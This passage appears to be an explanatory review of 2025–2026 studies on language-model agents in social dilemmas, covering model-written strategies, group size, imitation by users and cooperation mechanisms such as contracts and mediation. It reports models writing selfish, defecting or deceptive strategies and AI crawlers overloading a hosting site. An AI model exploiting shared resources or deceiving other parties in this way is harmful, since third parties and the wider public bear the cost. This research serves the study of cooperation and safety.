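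Without noise, aggressive outcomes were again less frequent than chance for every model and prompt, from both starts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, 2% of runs from an equal start ended aggressive, close to the 4% for its predecessor. Noise made aggressive outcomes more frequent in every comparison, and this time it sometimes raised them above chance. The highest figure was 77%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Prose prompt and an aggressive majority at the start.

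These results support the warning about self-critique more strongly than the GPT-4o results did. In all four models, self-critique raised the earnings of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones, and without noise it made aggressive outcomes more common from both starting populations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, starting with an aggressive majority, aggressive outcomes rose from 12% to 59%. Zúñiga Bolívar reports large differences between companies, but cautions that these could come partly from how well each model turns its descriptions into code.

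A different game can change the outcome much more. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write its strategies as Python programs, but each program could read its opponent's code. They asked for programs that maximised their payoff without deception, programs that used deception where it helped, and programs that simply maximised their payoff. They then calculated which kind would spread through a population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of non-deceptive programs and populations of deceptive programs were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

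In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. The plain payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix of strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may do better in the prisoner's dilemma because Tit-for-Tat is easy to write, whereas a good strategy for the Coin Game has to account for space and movement. If they are right, strategies written by language models are more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma than in most other games.

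## What happens when hundreds of language-model agents share a dilemma?

Willis and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the example of many AI assistants that depend on the same online service, which can answer only so many requests at a time. An assistant that floods the service may get its own user an answer sooner, but if they all do it, the service slows down for everyone. Something similar has already happened. In March 2025, SourceHut, a site that hosts software projects, reported that crawlers for language models kept overloading it.

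In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate against the one opponent who exploited it, but in a large group, a player who stops cooperating also hurts everyone who did nothing wrong. The 2026 study tests whether strategies written by language models still cooperate in groups, and what happens to those strategies when users copy the ones that earn the most.

### Three games for groups

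In all three games, the players know the number of rounds and choose to cooperate or defect in each one. They are anonymous, and after each round each player learns how many of the others cooperated but not which ones.

- **Public goods:** this is the linear game from Willis's work on reward transfer, with a multiplier of 2. Each player has one unit and contributes all of it or none. In a group of six, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If three contribute, they get 1 each and the other three get 2.
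- **Collective risk:** the group must reach a target together, as countries must to avert dangerous climate change. Here half the players have to contribute. Contributions that fall short of the target achieve nothing, and neither do those beyond it.
- **Common pool resource:** the players harvest a shared stock, such as fish, which grows back more slowly if they take too much. Strategies can respond to the size of the stock as well as to the other players.

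The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini at low reasoning effort. None of these is its company's strongest model. As in the 2025 study, the models wrote complete strategies in advance, which then ran as fixed code. The prompts asked for either a collective attitude, described as "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, described as "selfish", "self-interested", "individualistic" or "opportunistic". The models wrote 9,216 strategies, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

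### How the models' strategies differ

The first analysis runs each strategy through every history it could encounter in a four-player game of seven rounds. Each round, a player sees only how many of the other three cooperated, so there are 4,096 possible histories before the last round. The resulting profile shows how a strategy would behave in situations that rarely come up in ordinary play.

Collective strategies cooperated more than selfish ones, except that Claude's selfish strategies cooperated more than its collective ones in later rounds of the common pool game. This was probably because the selfish strategies had taken so much early on that the stock needed time to recover. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round.

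Gemini wrote the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective ones, so its two attitudes were the least distinct. In the public goods game, the strategies it wrote when asked to be "benevolent" were 1.27 away from its selfish ones on the paper's distance measure, compared with 2.21 for GPT and 2.58 for Claude.

The paper prints the most typical program for each model and attitude in the public goods game. The collective programs differ in whether they can rebuild cooperation after a bad start. GPT's contributes if at least half the group did so in the previous round, and otherwise defects. If a group of these programs ever falls below half, they all defect and never recover. Claude's still contributes a quarter of the time when nobody else does, and Gemini's has a 50% chance of returning to cooperation in each round after it has defected, so both can recover.

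All three typical selfish programs defect in the first round, and a group of identical copies of any one of them would defect throughout. They differ in how they react when others cooperate. GPT's defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others contributed. Gemini's may start contributing once half the group does, and then continues as long as it earns at least 1, the amount it would get if nobody contributed.

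In the second analysis, Willis and colleagues mix collective and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. They measure each group's welfare efficiency, which is its total reward on a scale from 0, the worst total possible in the game, to 1, the best. Gemini's mixtures maintained their efficiency best as the selfish share rose, particularly in the public goods game. The researchers say this is largely because Gemini's selfish strategies were far more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round. In the common pool game, small groups of Gemini's strategies did well even when most of them were selfish. In the collective risk game, no model's groups of 64 did well with a selfish majority, because those groups never reached the target.

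Word choice in the prompt also made a large difference. The word "collective" produced less cooperative strategies than its three synonyms. In the common pool game, all three models responded to "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those the synonyms produced. Developers who want a model to act for the group might therefore get quite different behaviour from instructions that seem to mean the same thing.

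### When users copy whoever earns more

The third analysis simulates 512 users, each with an agent that combines one of the three models with one of the two attitudes. In each generation, the agents play four games in random groups. Users then compare their earnings with a peer's and may switch to the peer's model and attitude. A setting called selection strength determines how much earnings affect that choice. When it is close to zero, a user switches half the time regardless of who earned more. When it is high, a user almost always copies a peer who earned more, even if the difference is small.

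These are the welfare efficiencies at the end, as percentages. The paper's main results use a selection strength of 1.

| Game and group size | Weak selection (0.25) | Main results (1) | Strong selection (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71 | 65 | 49 |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67 | 57 | 56 |
| Common pool, 4 | 83 | 91 | 94 |
| Public goods, 64 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
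| Common pool, 64 | 24 | 15 | 8 |

In the public goods game, which has a multiplier of 2, each contribution adds 1 to the total, so welfare efficiency equals the share of choices that were contributions. Players contributed 65% of the time in groups of 4 and 4% of the time in groups of 64.

In the main results, the 23% welfare efficiency for collective risk represents almost complete failure. Universal defection scores above 0 because the total is even lower when some players contribute but the group misses the target, which wastes their contributions. Under strong selection, 97% of users in groups of 64 had selfish agents and the groups never reached the target, yet welfare efficiency was still 24%.

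Welfare can be high even when few users have a collective agent. In the common pool game in groups of 4, strong selection left only 12% of users with a collective agent, but welfare efficiency rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies made up 87% of the population, and in small groups they preserve the stock well. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of collective agents, but its effect on welfare depended on which model's selfish strategies replaced them.

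The replacements were much worse in large groups. The overall results barely changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. With 16 games, GPT's selfish strategies held 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game, while Claude's and GPT's selfish strategies together held about two-thirds in the common pool game.

### Why small groups can protect cooperation

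An earlier version of the paper explains the advantage of small groups by group selection. Some small groups consist entirely of collective agents by chance. These groups earn far more than the rest, so other users copy them. If half of all agents are collective, the chance that a group is entirely collective is one in 16 for groups of 4 and about one in 18 billion billion for groups of 64.

Lucky grouping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When groups form at random, collective and selfish agents have equally cooperative groupmates on average, so lucky grouping alone does not make contributing advantageous. Playing 16 games per generation also gives luck more chance to even out, but it made almost no difference.

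Small groups also make it easier to influence the other players. Most of the printed programs respond to how many of the others contributed. In a group of 4, each player is one of the three that an opponent counts, so its choice can easily determine whether the others cooperate in the next round. In a group of 64, it is one of 63 and its choice rarely changes anyone's response, so an agent can expect to defect without causing the others to do the same.

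### Is it the size of the group or the incentive?

The larger groups also faced a harder problem. In the public goods game, the multiplier stays at 2 however many players there are, so a contributor gets back 0.5 per unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 per unit in the small group and about 0.97 in the large one. These figures are calculated from the payoff formula and are not among the study's results. The return per unit is also Willis's self-interest level for the game, so agents in the group of 64 would have to give away about 97% of their reward before contributing became the better choice.

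The fall from 65% to 4% therefore reflects both the larger number of players and each player's weaker reason to contribute. The February abstract includes both effects in its warning of poor outcomes "when the relative benefit of cooperation diminishes and population sizes increase". The earlier version also includes a repeat of the second analysis for public goods with a multiplier of 3, which gave similar results. This does little to separate the two effects, because the change raises the return in a group of 64 only from 0.03 to 0.05.

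Weak incentives are realistic for many large groups. If one assistant among thousands sends fewer requests to an overloaded service, its own user will hardly notice an improvement. But the result does not apply to every large population. Willis's work on reward transfer shows that a ring of 100 players, each of whom affects only one neighbour, needs no more sharing than a pair. The 2026 games are all of the harder kind, where each choice affects the whole group.

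Willis and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real agents usually have more than two actions, and may be able to identify and talk to each other. Communication could help them agree on a plan, though the researchers doubt that it is practical in very large groups. Users may not know how much other people's agents earn, and even if they do, brand loyalty or the cost of switching may stop them from changing agents. The researchers present the simulations as evidence of a risk and of differences between models, not as a prediction of what will happen when companies deploy such agents.

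### What changed after February

Willis and colleagues reported in their February abstract that newer models tended to leave the group worse off than older ones did when agents put individual gain first. The revised abstract omits this claim. In it, they report large differences between models and say that imitation leads to mostly selfish populations with low welfare in larger groups.

The earlier version tested six models, including older ones such as Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The revised one tests three, all fairly recent, so it provides no evidence for or against the claim about newer models. The earlier version's prompts asked for "exploitative" strategies instead of selfish ones, and used "collective" without the synonyms that later led to more cooperation. Players could also see each other's actions, whereas in the revised version they see only the total.

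The earlier simulation of imitation also used a different rule, in which the most successful agents kept their strategies and the rest copied others in proportion to their earnings, with some random changes. Even so, welfare efficiency was again lower in large groups, falling from 20% to 12% for public goods, from 52% to 20% for collective risk and from 73% to 5% for the common pool. The decline with group size is therefore fairly robust to how the researchers model imitation and to whether players are anonymous.

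The ranking of the models is less stable. In the earlier version, Claude's exploitative strategies won all 100 public goods simulations at both group sizes, and nearly all the large-group simulations of the other games. In the revised version, GPT's selfish strategies did best in two of the three games in large groups. Neither version is good evidence that one company's models are generally more harmful.

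### Changing the models or changing the rules

Willis and colleagues advise developers to consider both how well a model serves its user and how it affects society. They suggest using training or default instructions to bias models towards collective welfare. This would make a model somewhat less useful to its user, but developers already accept some loss of usefulness when they prevent misuse. However, the simulations also show why a company might not do this. If users switch to whichever model earns more, a model that holds back for the common good will lose customers to one that does not.

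The advice for designers of systems in which agents interact is to expect competition to push agents towards defection, and to set up mechanisms or institutions that support cooperation. The paper leaves open which mechanisms would work for language models.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare four mechanisms. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. Without any mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This fits the February claim about newer models, although here the models chose their own moves and played each game once.

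The researchers then added one of the following mechanisms.

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the history of that partner's previous partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance. The plan can be to cooperate only if the others also delegate.
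- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan and the players voted on which to use. The table shows average rewards, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which the more successful models spread.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
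|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection made outcomes worse when there was no mechanism, but much better when there was one. Competition among users spreads whatever the rules reward, so it isn't harmful in itself. Under these mechanisms, agents that cooperated with each other earned more. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this gives mechanisms an advantage over prompting or training models to be kind, because nobody can ensure that every agent in an open system has received the same instructions.

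Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among selfish players. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, and the models were much better at finding the cooperative one under some mechanisms than others. Tewolde suggests that contracts are easy to act on because the new incentives are explicit, while agents have to interpret a reputation. He cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that others might produce a different ranking.

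Contracts are the closest of the four to Willis's reward transfer, since both involve payments between players. Their success is encouraging for his approach, but the payments in *CoopEval* depend on specific actions, whereas his agents share a fixed fraction of whatever they earn. Three of the *CoopEval* games also had only two players, and the public goods game had three. Getting 64 agents to accept a contract is much harder than getting three to accept one, especially when each could gain by staying out while the others sign. The poor results for reputation also suggest that just removing anonymity from Willis's large groups might not help much.

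*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies group size more directly, but in a coordination game where agents have no reason to defect. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and over many meetings a population usually settles on one word.

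Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, every simulation that reached agreement settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and pair of words. Sometimes the group chose the word its members had initially disfavoured. With one pair of words, this happened with Llama only in groups of six or more, so a test on a smaller group would have missed it. Quadir, who describes the study for City St George's, University of London, reports that the simulations included up to a million agents and that the researchers recommend testing a wide range of group sizes.

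The study does not show that larger groups are more selfish, and Flint and colleagues say researchers still need to test how size affects cooperation. But its design avoids the main ambiguity in Willis's results. Agents always meet in pairs for the same points, so a larger population does not weaken anyone's incentive to cooperate. A comparable test for the public goods game would raise the multiplier with the group size, to 32 for 64 players, so that contributors still got back half of what they put in. The comparison would be imperfect because the benefit to the group would be far greater, but it would show whether agents in large groups defect even when they lose no more by contributing than agents in small groups do.
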